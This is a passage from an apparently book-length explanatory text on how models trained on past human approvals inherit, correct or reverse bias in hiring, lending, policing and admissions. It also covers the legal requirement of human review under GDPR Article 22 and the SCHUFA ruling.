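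judge's accuracy = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The model consists of the judge's weighted sum and nothing else. A weighted sum reproduces itself perfectly, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and the second term disappears:

model's accuracy = *G*·*R*ₑ

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the model's gain over the judge:

gain = *G*·*R*ₑ·(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C*·√(1 − *R*ₑ²)·√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

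The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by applying the weights inconsistently. The second is the value of the insights the weighted sum leaves out. The model is more accurate than the judge when the first term is larger.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg tested the formula on a task where the correct answers were known. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected the results of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores per patient. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used the scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist from their ratings, and used the diagnoses only to check whether the psychologist or the model was more accurate.

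For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The formula gives

gain = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.072 − 0.046 ≈ 0.03

| | Accuracy of the ratings | Accuracy of a model of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The gain of 0.03 was small, but 25 of the 29 models beat the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built the models from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons. The psychologists believed that psychosis appeared in complicated patterns across the scores, which a weighted sum would miss. Any accuracy they gained from reading those patterns was smaller than the accuracy they lost to noise in their judgments.

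The second row of the table matters more for bias. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists improved Goldberg's accuracy figures more than modeling a typical psychologist did, but modeling the average then reduced accuracy slightly. Averaging had already canceled much of the noise, raising *R*ₛ from 0.77 to 0.89, so a model had little left to remove. The psychologists' valid insights also stood out more clearly in the average, with *C* rising to 0.13, so discarding them reduced accuracy more.

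Even after averaging and modeling had reduced the noise, the psychologists' accuracy was 0.33, well below the 0.46 reached by the best weights for the same 11 scores. A model's accuracy is *G*·*R*ₑ, so the whole shortfall comes from *G*, which was 0.72 for the average. As a group, the psychologists gave some scores too much weight and others too little, and neither averaging nor modeling corrected this. Bootstrapping therefore removes noise but leaves shared bias in place, as Cronbach and Gleser warned in a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes.

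Armstrong describes an older study, published in 1917, in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the yield. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of their ratings matched them closely, but the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual harvest. The model's weights did at least show that the experts gave too much importance to the length of the ear.

A model can do worse than the judges it imitates because it applies their mistake without exception. Armstrong cites a study of 116 interviewers who assessed 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military. The interviewers' overall ratings correlated at 0.230 with later disciplinary records, and models of the interviewers reached only 0.216. The interviewers had given credit for independence, and the models did so every time, though there is little reason to expect independence to prevent desertion or imprisonment.

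Such losses are uncommon. Of the 11 comparisons that Armstrong reviewed, the models won eight, tied two and lost this one. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks and found that the model was more accurate in 42 of them, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain averaged 0.12 when the judges were novices but only 0.03 when they were experts, and the uncertainty range for experts included zero. Experienced underwriters and admissions officers are closer to the experts, so a company that replaces them with a model of their decisions should expect a modest improvement in accuracy at best, though it may still save a great deal of their time.

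### Does the model contain any expertise?

The usual explanation of bootstrapping is that experts have a good strategy but apply it badly. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested whether the strategy is good. If the experts' weights contain real expertise, they should predict better than random weights.

One of his examples was admission to the PhD program in psychology at the University of Oregon. Faculty members rated 111 students who had been in the program for a while, on a scale from "dropped out of the program in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes compared these ratings with predictions based on three facts known at admission: the student's standard entrance test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. The admissions committee's own assessments correlated at 0.19 with the later ratings,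 and those of a model of the committee correlated at 0.25.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then generated 10,000 models with weights of random size. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favor. They also tried putting the features on a common scale and giving each the same weight.

| Task | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
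|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon PhD admissions | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On average, the random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat both on every task. This is partly because weighted sums of the same features tend to be similar when every feature points in the right direction. For example, if two features are unrelated and equally spread out, a score that counts the first double still has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second double. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which features to look at and knowing which way each one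 points, but bad at combining them.

The Oregon comparison is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. The committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to measure the committee's accuracy. With so few students, a difference between 0.19 and 0.25 could easily be chance. The comparison also has a selective labels problem, because it covers only students the committee had admitted. The committee's assessments varied less among these students than among all applicants, which probably made the committee look less accurate. The results on the other tasks do not depend on whom the judges admitted, and there too the model was more accurate than the judges.

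Dawes's result weakens the case for training on approvals. An organization that mainly wants consistency can ask its experts which features matter and in which direction, then weight them equally. The resulting score cannot inherit distorted weights from past decisions, although the experts could still choose a bad feature or get its direction wrong. The method suits a short list of features whose directions are obvious. It would not help a company screen résumés by thousands of words and phrases, because nobody can state the direction of each one in advance.

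### How inconsistent recruiters can correct their own bias

Removing noise from approvers' judgments can hurt the people they share a bias against, because an inconsistent approver sometimes approves them. Armstrong makes this point about academic journals, whose reviewers he considers biased against surprising findings. He writes that researchers with such findings should hope the review system is unreliable.

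In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. When a biased recruiter makes an exception, the company learns how someone it would normally reject performs. An algorithm trained on those results can correct the bias if there are enough exceptions.

In Cowgill's theoretical model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. One belongs to a group whose members pass the interview with probability *p*₁, and the other to a group with a lower probability, *p*₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker group, but temporary influences such as the weather or a sports result also affect the choice. The recruiter therefore picks the stronger candidate in a share *q* of cases, less than half. Engineers then train an algorithm to predict success from the records. The records show only who passed, so a candidate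 who never got an interview counts as a failure.

A stronger candidate appears in the records as a success only if the recruiter chose her and she then passed, which has a probability of *q*·*p*₁. For a weaker candidate, the probability is (1 − *q*)·*p*₀. The algorithm always selects from the group with the higher figure, so it selects the stronger candidates when *q*·*p*₁ > (1 − *q*)·*p*₀. Rearranging gives

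*q* > *p*₀/(*p*₀ + *p*₁)

Suppose that 60% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group would pass. The threshold is then 0.3/0.9, or one third.

| Recruiter picks the stronger candidate | Algorithm's score for the stronger group | Algorithm's score for the weaker group | Pass rate with the recruiter | Pass rate with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
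| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

With no noise, the algorithm copies the recruiter's bias. With a little noise, it does worse than the recruiter, because it always takes the higher score and so loses the useful exceptions the recruiter made one time in five. It switches to the stronger group and improves on the recruiter only when the noise is above the threshold.

The correction works best when the recruiter's bias greatly lowers the quality of the candidates selected. If the pass rates were 60% and 50%, the recruiter would have to pick the stronger candidate more than 45% of the time, which is close to chance. If the two groups were equally good, the threshold would be 50%, so any bias would survive. An algorithm with no other information would then never select anyone from the group that the recruiter disfavored. The mechanism is therefore least able to correct discrimination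 against equally qualified people, which is the most familiar kind.

The mechanism also depends on what the algorithm learns to predict, because noise cannot correct a bias if the algorithm is trained on the biased decisions. In Cowgill's model, the algorithm predicts who passes the interview. If the engineers trained it on the recruiter's choices instead, the stronger group's score would be *q* and the weaker group's would be 1 − *q*. Since *q* is less than half, the algorithm would always select the weaker group, whatever the pass rates were.

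Even a label based on later success can be biased, because interviewers also make judgments. If they wrongly fail more than half of the candidates in the stronger group who deserve to pass, fewer than 30% of that group will pass, and the algorithm will favor the weaker group even if the recruiter chose at random. The recruiter's exceptions also have to be random, because if he interviews candidates from the disfavored group only when something outside the file impresses him, their results will make the whole group look better than it is.

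Above the threshold, the bias shrinks but does not disappear. In the last row of the table, the stronger candidates are twice as likely to pass, but their score is only a third higher. Cowgill shows that the scores would reflect the true difference only if the recruiter had chosen at random. An algorithm that also considered grades and experience could still pass over somewhat better candidates from the disfavored group.

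An algorithm that corrects its recruiters must also disagree with them. In the last row, it agrees with the recruiter only 40% of the time, whereas in the first row it always agrees. A company that tested its algorithm by agreement with past decisions, as St George's did, would prefer the one in the first row, which corrects none of the recruiter's mistakes. Cowgill also doubts that experts' decisions make the best training data. Experts may judge better than novices on average, but if they share a bias and rarely deviate from it, their records contain few of the exceptions that would reveal it.

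### A field experiment in hiring

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested these ideas at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications, each labeled by whether the applicant eventually received a job offer. The algorithm therefore predicted success in the interviews and not just the recruiters' choice of whom to interview. Applicants who had never been interviewed counted as failures, as in the theory.

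Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and flagged about 800 to whom it gave at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these received an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual screening by recruiters. Neither the recruiters nor the interviewers knew about the algorithm. On their own, recruiters interviewed about half of the flagged candidates. The automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the recruiters would have turned down.

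These extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters favored, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were moderately more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, as measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. The first result is surprising because one would expect the candidates favored by both to do best. It suggests that a recruiter's rejection of a candidate the algorithm favored did not predict poor performance.

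The gains came mainly from non-traditional candidates, such as those who lacked a referral or previous experience, or whose degree came from a less prestigious college. Cowgill reports that recruiters had judged such candidates in a biased but inconsistent way, which is what the theory requires. This finding appears in the abstract and introduction of the March 2020 draft, but the sections on differences between candidates and on the role of noise are empty. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm found people whom the recruiters had missed, but weaker evidence that it did so because the old decisions were noisy.

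The experiment was also small, since thirty percent of about 400 candidates is only about 120 people, and fewer still were hired. The algorithm could give a candidate an interview but never take one away, so if it had learned to undervalue some group, members of that group could still get an interview through the recruiters. A company that let the algorithm reject people would remove this protection, and the experiment does not show what would happen to those candidates.

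The experiment does reveal a weakness in judging an algorithm by its weights. Cowgill found that the algorithm often helped candidates with characteristics it weighted negatively, and hurt those with characteristics it weighted positively. An algorithm may penalize inexperience and still increase the number of inexperienced people hired, if the recruiters had penalized it more. A test like Collier's has the same weakness because it cannot show whether a group would do better with human screeners, which an organization needs to know when choosing between them and an algorithm.

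*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on AI assessment of job interviews, reports several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments but not in the AI's. This supports the general claim that software can be less biased than the people it replaces, whatever the reason.

Cowgill's results also show recruiters deferring to the algorithm. In the half of the experiment with automatic interviews, the company told recruiters that the algorithm had chosen a candidate and asked whether they agreed. Leaving aside candidates who withdrew, they agreed in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when recruiters judged flagged candidates without knowing the algorithm's choice. Disagreement was therefore 25 percentage points lower, an authority shift that occurred even though nobody had told the recruiters how the algorithm worked or how well it performed. Deferring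 was probably sensible here, since the recruiters' assessments added nothing to the algorithm's predictions of who would pass. But as recruiters defer, they also stop making the inconsistent choices that, in Cowgill's theory, allow an algorithm to correct their bias.

A company can replace those accidental exceptions with deliberate ones. Cowgill notes that noise is an inefficient way to experiment, because the exceptions aren't directed to the candidates the company knows least about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) argue that ordinary hiring algorithms rely only on past records and so select from groups with a proven track record. They built a résumé-screening algorithm that also explores, by giving candidates from underrepresented groups credit for how good they might turn out to be. The company then learns about these groups without relying on recruiters' inconsistent decisions.

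## How the choice of training label decides whether bias is passed on

St George's built its program to match its assessors' decisions, while the company in Cowgill's experiment trained its algorithm on which applicants eventually received job offers. This difference in labels explains much of the disagreement between the two views. Approvers' bias can distort the labels themselves or affect only which cases are labeled, and these can have opposite effects on the model.

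### Outcomes that nobody observes

An organization that wants to learn from results faces the problem of selective labels, because it sees no results for the people it rejected. Courts have the same problem as lenders, since a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar gaps in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

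*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records of 390,644 loan applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. The lender rejected 337,277 applications and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644, or 16%, ended in default. The default rate for all applicants would have been 2% if every rejected applicant had repaid, and 89% if none had. The repayment records alone cannot show where in that range the true figure lies.

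Engineers have three main ways to train a model on such records. They can use the decision as the label, since every case has one. They can use the outcome and leave out everyone the approvers rejected. Or they can keep the rejected applicants and record each as a failure, as the company Cowgill studied did with applicants it had never interviewed.

### One set of applicants, three labels

Suppose a company's applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, and their files differ only in the group they list. In both groups, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An interviewer can judge each applicant's quality accurately but does not record it. The interviewer approves anyone in group A with a quality of at least 50 but requires at least 70 from group B. Engineers then train a model on the files.

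| What the model learns to predict | Group A (bar of 50) | Group B (bar of 70) | Group the model favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision, for all applicants | 50% approved | 30% approved | A |
| Quality, for approved applicants only | 75 | 85 | B |
| Quality, counting rejected applicants as zero | 37.5 | 25.5 | A |
| True average quality | 50 | 50 | Neither |

The approved members of group B range from 70 to 100, so they average 85. Counting the other 70% of the group as zero brings the average down to 0.3 × 85 = 25.5. For any bar *t*, the formulas are:

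- approval rate = (100 − *t*)%
- average quality among the approved = (100 + *t*)/2
- average quality with rejected applicants as zero = 50 − *t*²/200

When a prejudiced interviewer sets a higher bar for group B, the group's approval rate falls, and so does its average score if rejected candidates count as zeros. A model trained on either measure ranks group B below group A, and the gap widens as the interviewer becomes more prejudiced. But the average score among approved group B candidates rises, because only stronger candidates clear the higher bar. A model trained only on approved candidates therefore ranks group B above group A.

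### When bias reverses

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth prove that the same pattern holds much more generally. Their main example is police searches, where prejudice lowers the decision threshold instead of raising it. An officer searches a white pedestrian if the estimated chance of finding contraband is at least *c*, and an African American pedestrian if it is at least *c* − τ, where τ measures the officer's bias.

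As the officers' bias τ grows, they search more African Americans on weak evidence, and a smaller share of those searches finds anything. A model trained on the results of searches therefore predicts a lower risk for African Americans and recommends searching fewer of them, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. A model inherits the bias if it is trained to predict whether officers searched someone, or if its training records count everyone who was not searched as carrying nothing. It then recommends more searches of African Americans as τ grows.

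The reversal comes from information that the approver had and the model lacks. For a model trained only on selected cases,

prediction = average outcome for everyone with the same file + average unrecorded advantage of those selected

In the hiring example, the average across everyone in each group is 50. The unrecorded advantage is 25 points for group A and 35 for group B, and the model wrongly attributes it to group membership.

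If the interviewer knew only what was in the file, accepted applicants would have no unrecorded advantage. A higher bar would remove some kinds of applicants from the records altogether, but it would not change the average result for the kinds that remained. The model would have less to learn from, but its predictions for those remaining kinds would be right.

Reversal also depends on the form the prejudice takes. Rambachan and Roth assume what economists call taste-based discrimination, in which approvers judge both groups equally well but act as though accepting someone from one group had an added drawback. They show that the result holds with some random noise in those judgments, but warn that other kinds of discrimination may lead to different conclusions. Suppose the interviewer cannot tell good from bad candidates in group B and approves 30% of them at random. Those approved would average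 50, against 75 for group A, and the model would favor group A.

A model that isn't given race can still reverse bias. If the other features identify a person's group perfectly, the results are the same as if race were an input. Proxies such as the sports club on a résumé can bring back recruiters' prejudice when the label is their decision. When the label is a fair outcome, proxies that identify the group perfectly would bring back the reversal instead. If the features identify the group only partly, more bias among the approvers can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

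### A simulation with New York police stops

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with records of more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk program from 2008 to 2013. To see what happened as officers became more biased, they created the bias artificially.

The researchers kept only the stops that had led to a search, because only those showed whether the person was carrying contraband. They used part of these records to build a predictor of contraband based on the person's race, age, gender and build, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then applied the predictor to the other searches, kept the half that met its threshold, and treated the rest as though they had never happened. By changing the thresholds for African Americans and white people, they raised the African American share of the searches they kept from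 80% to 95%.

Finally, they trained a model on each of the three labels without showing it the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for whatever an officer notices but the records omit. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of its predictions, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more.

The simulation shows that reversal can appear with real features and ordinary statistical methods. It does not show that New York's officers had this kind of bias, because the simulated officers were built to fit the theory. They used the same accurate predictor for everyone and differed only in the threshold they set.

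### Why reversal is not fairness

Rambachan and Roth argue that if a search rule trained on biased officers' results is unfair to African Americans, a rule trained on unbiased officers' results would be at least as unfair. It would search at least as many African Americans and treat white people the same way the first rule does. They don't claim that a model which reverses bias is fair.

In the hiring example, reversal makes the model's predictions worse. The model overrates group A by 25 points and group B by 35. If the company used the model to hire, the model would pick group B first. Since it has no measure of each applicant's quality, those hires would average 50, compared with about 79 for the prejudiced interviewer's choices. The company would find that its hires from group B fell 35 points short of their predicted quality, which a manager could easily mistake for evidence against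 the group. The people the prejudice harmed, those in group B with qualities between 50 and 70, would still have been rejected.

Reversal can also hurt a group that approvers tried to help. If the interviewer had lowered the bar for group B to 30, those approved would have averaged 65, and the model would have ranked group B below group A even though the two groups are equally good. A university could run into this problem if it trained a model on the grades of students it had admitted under an affirmative action policy.

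### When the outcome is another approval

The theory assumes that the outcome is measured without bias. Loan repayment comes fairly close, but employers often use an interview score or a manager's rating, which is another approval label. If managers share the interviewer's prejudice and mark down everyone in group B by 20 points, the average for group B's approved members falls from 85 to 65, below group A's 75, and the model inherits the bias. In this example, any deduction of more than 10 points would have this effect.

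Even the result of a police search can depend on the officer who reports it. Rambachan and Roth mention officers who fabricate evidence against African Americans or ignore evidence against white people.

Some fields have no agreed outcome to use as a training label. *Artificial or intelligent*, an article on machine learning in medical selection, describes the "criterion problem": people disagree about what makes a good doctor. Researchers have often relied on supervisors' ratings instead. To fix its program by switching to an outcome label, St George's would first have had to decide what a good outcome was and find a way to measure it that didn't bring back the same prejudices.

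### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders have a better outcome label than medical schools do, but they lack it for the people they reject. Many try to estimate whether those people would have repaid, which is called reject inference. The crudest method counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another trains a model on accepted borrowers, uses it to score the rejected applicants, and labels those above a certain risk as defaulters. A third method, parceling, groups rejected applicants by score and labels a share of each group as defaulters, usually a larger share than among accepted borrowers with similar scores.

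These methods rely on assumptions that a lender usually cannot check. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, point out that traditional approaches often assume rejected clients would behave like accepted ones, though the two groups may differ.

To find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a lender has to make loans that it would normally refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the results of 1,967 loans in Spain that the online lender Monedo had approved at random. In 66% of these loans, the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in its usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 16–27% of the people it rejected would have repaid.

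The researchers tried different ways of handling the rejected applicants when training models, then tested the models on the random loans. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a model rates a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is for a lender that accepts the safest-looking 20–40% of applicants.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | Ranking accuracy | Bad loans among those accepted |
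|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a score threshold | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Label only selected applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting every rejected applicant as a failure passes on bias, according to Rambachan and Roth's theory. It was also the least accurate approach, so lenders have a commercial reason to avoid it. The threshold and parceling methods did about as well as leaving rejected applicants out.

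Kozodoi and colleagues got the best result with their own method, which labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes are easiest for a simple model to predict. It labels more of them bad than good, retrains, and repeats until the estimated performance stops improving. But they describe reject inference as a hard problem with modest potential.

Monedo had automated its approvals, so its decisions probably depended little on information missing from the files. Lenders whose staff often overrule the model face a harder problem. In simulations, the researchers' method did worse than the Heckman model, an older statistical correction designed for unseen information, once staff used a feature missing from the lending model's data to override more than 20% of decisions. The Heckman model performed very badly when staff made few overrides, and a lender usually can't tell from its data which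 situation it is in.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for unseen information with a shadow variable, a fact about applicants that helps predict repayment but did not influence approval once repayment and the other recorded features are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. He argues that this was bound to happen because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any characteristic that helps, so the facts that would make good shadow variables have already influenced its decisions.

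De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when approvers had no extra information. One correction gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. It cannot help with a kind of applicant the lender has always rejected, because the records contain no such borrowers.

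Researchers know less about how reject inference affects fairness. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, warns that if a lender has unfairly rejected many members of a protected group, reject inference might amplify the bias. With parceling, for example, a lender that assumes a high default rate among rejected applicants will label many good borrowers from that group as bad.

Missing outcomes do more damage when a lender tests a model than when it trains one. In one set of simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on accepted borrowers predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. They estimated that correcting the training would add $2.97 to the profit on an average loan of $375, while correcting the test and using it to choose how many applicants to accept would add $29.27. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems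 in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants also misstate how fair a lending model would be to applicants as a whole. A lender could choose a fair label, pass its own fairness test, and still be unfair to the people it used to reject.

### Trying the candidates a company knows least about

Random approvals solve the problem directly, but about two thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad. An organization can learn more cheaply by choosing which applicants to try. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared an exploring algorithm with ordinary supervised learning, which relies only on past records.

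Li and colleagues used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters had rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews had led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and the label was whether the applicant was hired. They did not use the recruiters' interview decisions as the label, or count applicants who weren't interviewed as failures, because either choice would assume that the recruiters' decisions were right.

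The ordinary model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of getting the job if interviewed. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is higher for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. Suppose a typical applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and an unusual applicant has 9% with an uncertainty of 4 points. Their scores are about 14 and 17, so the unusual applicant gets the interview. As the company interviews more people like her, the uncertainty shrinks, and the company keeps choosing them only if enough succeed.

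Li and colleagues then worked out which applicants from January 2018 to April 2019 each algorithm would have selected, updating both algorithms after every 100 applicants. About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| | Recruiters | Ordinary supervised learning | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
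| Estimated share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose applicants who were much more likely to get the job than those the recruiters chose. But the ordinary model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. Both had the same label and initial training data, so a good label alone does not protect groups that appear rarely in the records. It also matters whether the algorithm looks for more evidence about them.

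The ordinary model's result may not contradict Rambachan and Roth, because the recruiters seem to have had little useful information that the model lacked. They never met the applicants, and the company's software reduced each résumé to a standard set of fields. If the recruiters had known more and been biased against Black and Hispanic applicants, one might expect the model to favor those groups, because it learned only from the outcomes of selected applicants.

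Because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, Li and colleagues could test whether recruiters spotted talent that the records missed. If recruiters could do this, the strict ones should have chosen better applicants than the lenient ones, but the strict recruiters' choices were no more likely to get the job. A higher bar for Black and Hispanic applicants would therefore not have made those who passed it exceptional, so nothing would have caused a reversal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the managers who made the final hiring decisions may also have been biased.

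When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, 14% of the applicants it chose were still Black or Hispanic, and quality fell only slightly. When they instead required the ordinary model's choices to match the makeup of the applicant pool, only about 10% of those chosen would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' choices. Li and colleagues think this happened because applications arrived continuously, so the quota forced the model to choose roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from every hundred, however strong that batch was.

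The 32% and 27% figures are estimates, because the company interviewed only applicants its recruiters had picked. For the algorithms' other choices, Li and colleagues relied on the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. They got more direct evidence by comparing the ordinary model with one trained to imitate the recruiters, using only applicants the company had interviewed. When the two models disagreed, 17–19% of the applicants preferred by the ordinary model got the job, compared with 5–7% of those preferred by the imitation. Both models were trained on the same company's records and differed mainly in their labels.

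It is less certain whether the exploring algorithm's choices would have done well at work, because the researchers had performance ratings for only 180 employees and promotion records for 233. In this small group, the people whom the imitation model scored highly were less likely to receive a top rating, so this doesn't support the idea that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers.

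The exploring algorithm would have decided only whom to interview. The company's staff would still have voted on every job offer, and the algorithm would have learned from those votes.

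## The view that a person must make the final decision

The company in that study let its staff make the final hiring decisions. Many lawyers and regulators recommend the same for all important decisions about people, however accurate the algorithm becomes. They are mainly concerned with who has authority, and want an identifiable person to decide each case, give reasons and answer for the result.

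### Accountability, missing facts and objections

A manager can question or dismiss an underwriter who wrongly refuses a loan, and a court can make her testify. Nobody can do this to a model. The applicant may still be able to sue the company that uses the model, but a lawsuit comes long after the decision and is rarely worth the cost. An underwriter who expects to have to explain her decision has a reason to take care before she makes it.

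A person can also give a reason that others can test. If the underwriter says she refused the loan because the applicant's income had halved, the applicant can dispute the figure, and her manager can check how she treated similar applicants. She may be hiding her real reason, but she has at least committed herself to one. Software can list the features that lowered a score, but in a model trained on approval labels, a feature lowers the score because past approvers tended to reject people who had it. The list explains the score but doesn't justify it, and the same is true of Franglen's answer to the staff at St George's that the program's rules came from earlier admissions.

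The second argument is that a person can take account of facts missing from the file. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who collected the patient data that Goldberg used, gave a well-known example in the 1950s. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Meehl nevertheless thought that people should overrule a formula only rarely, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *m* be the share of cases in which a missing fact makes the model wrong, *h* the chance that the reviewer catches such a case, and *f* the chance that she wrongly overrides a correct decision. If the model makes no other errors and all mistakes are equally costly, her review reduces errors only when

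*m* × *h* > (1 − *m*) × *f*

Suppose missing facts make the model wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 15. Her review then reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 15 of the other 980 cases, or about 1.5%. She also needs facts the model lacks. An interviewer or a judge at a hearing can learn such facts, but a recruiter who reads the same standardized résumé fields as the model learns very few.

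The third argument is that a person can listen to an objection that no designer anticipated, while a model can use it only if it fits one of the model's features. The right to object has some value even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model, because the applicant gets an answer to the point she raised. But to object, she has to know why she was rejected. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, Kerry Thornhill argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough unless people can identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong.

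The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, and that a complicated formula was not a sufficient explanation.

These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't make that person a good check on inherited bias. Suppose the underwriters who distrusted freelancers review recommendations from a model trained on their own decisions. The model recommends rejecting all 20 freelancers who changed clients, and the underwriters agree every time. An outsider would be more likely to object, but the obvious people for a lender to choose as reviewers are the staff whose decisions trained the model.

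### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

If a law requires a human decision, courts need a way to tell whether a person made the decision or only signed off on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

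The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company could pay someone to click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Guidance that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 is meant to close it by counting human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

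The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also said that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank, which had not calculated it, could not.

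The ruling places legal duties on whoever influences the outcome, even if someone else signs the decision. This is close to the idea of an authority shift, although banks would also have refused nearly everyone with a low score if they had judged applicants independently and happened to agree with SCHUFA. The court set no percentage at which a company counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, so a lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of five can't be sure whether the ruling covers its decisions.

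### Oversight and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

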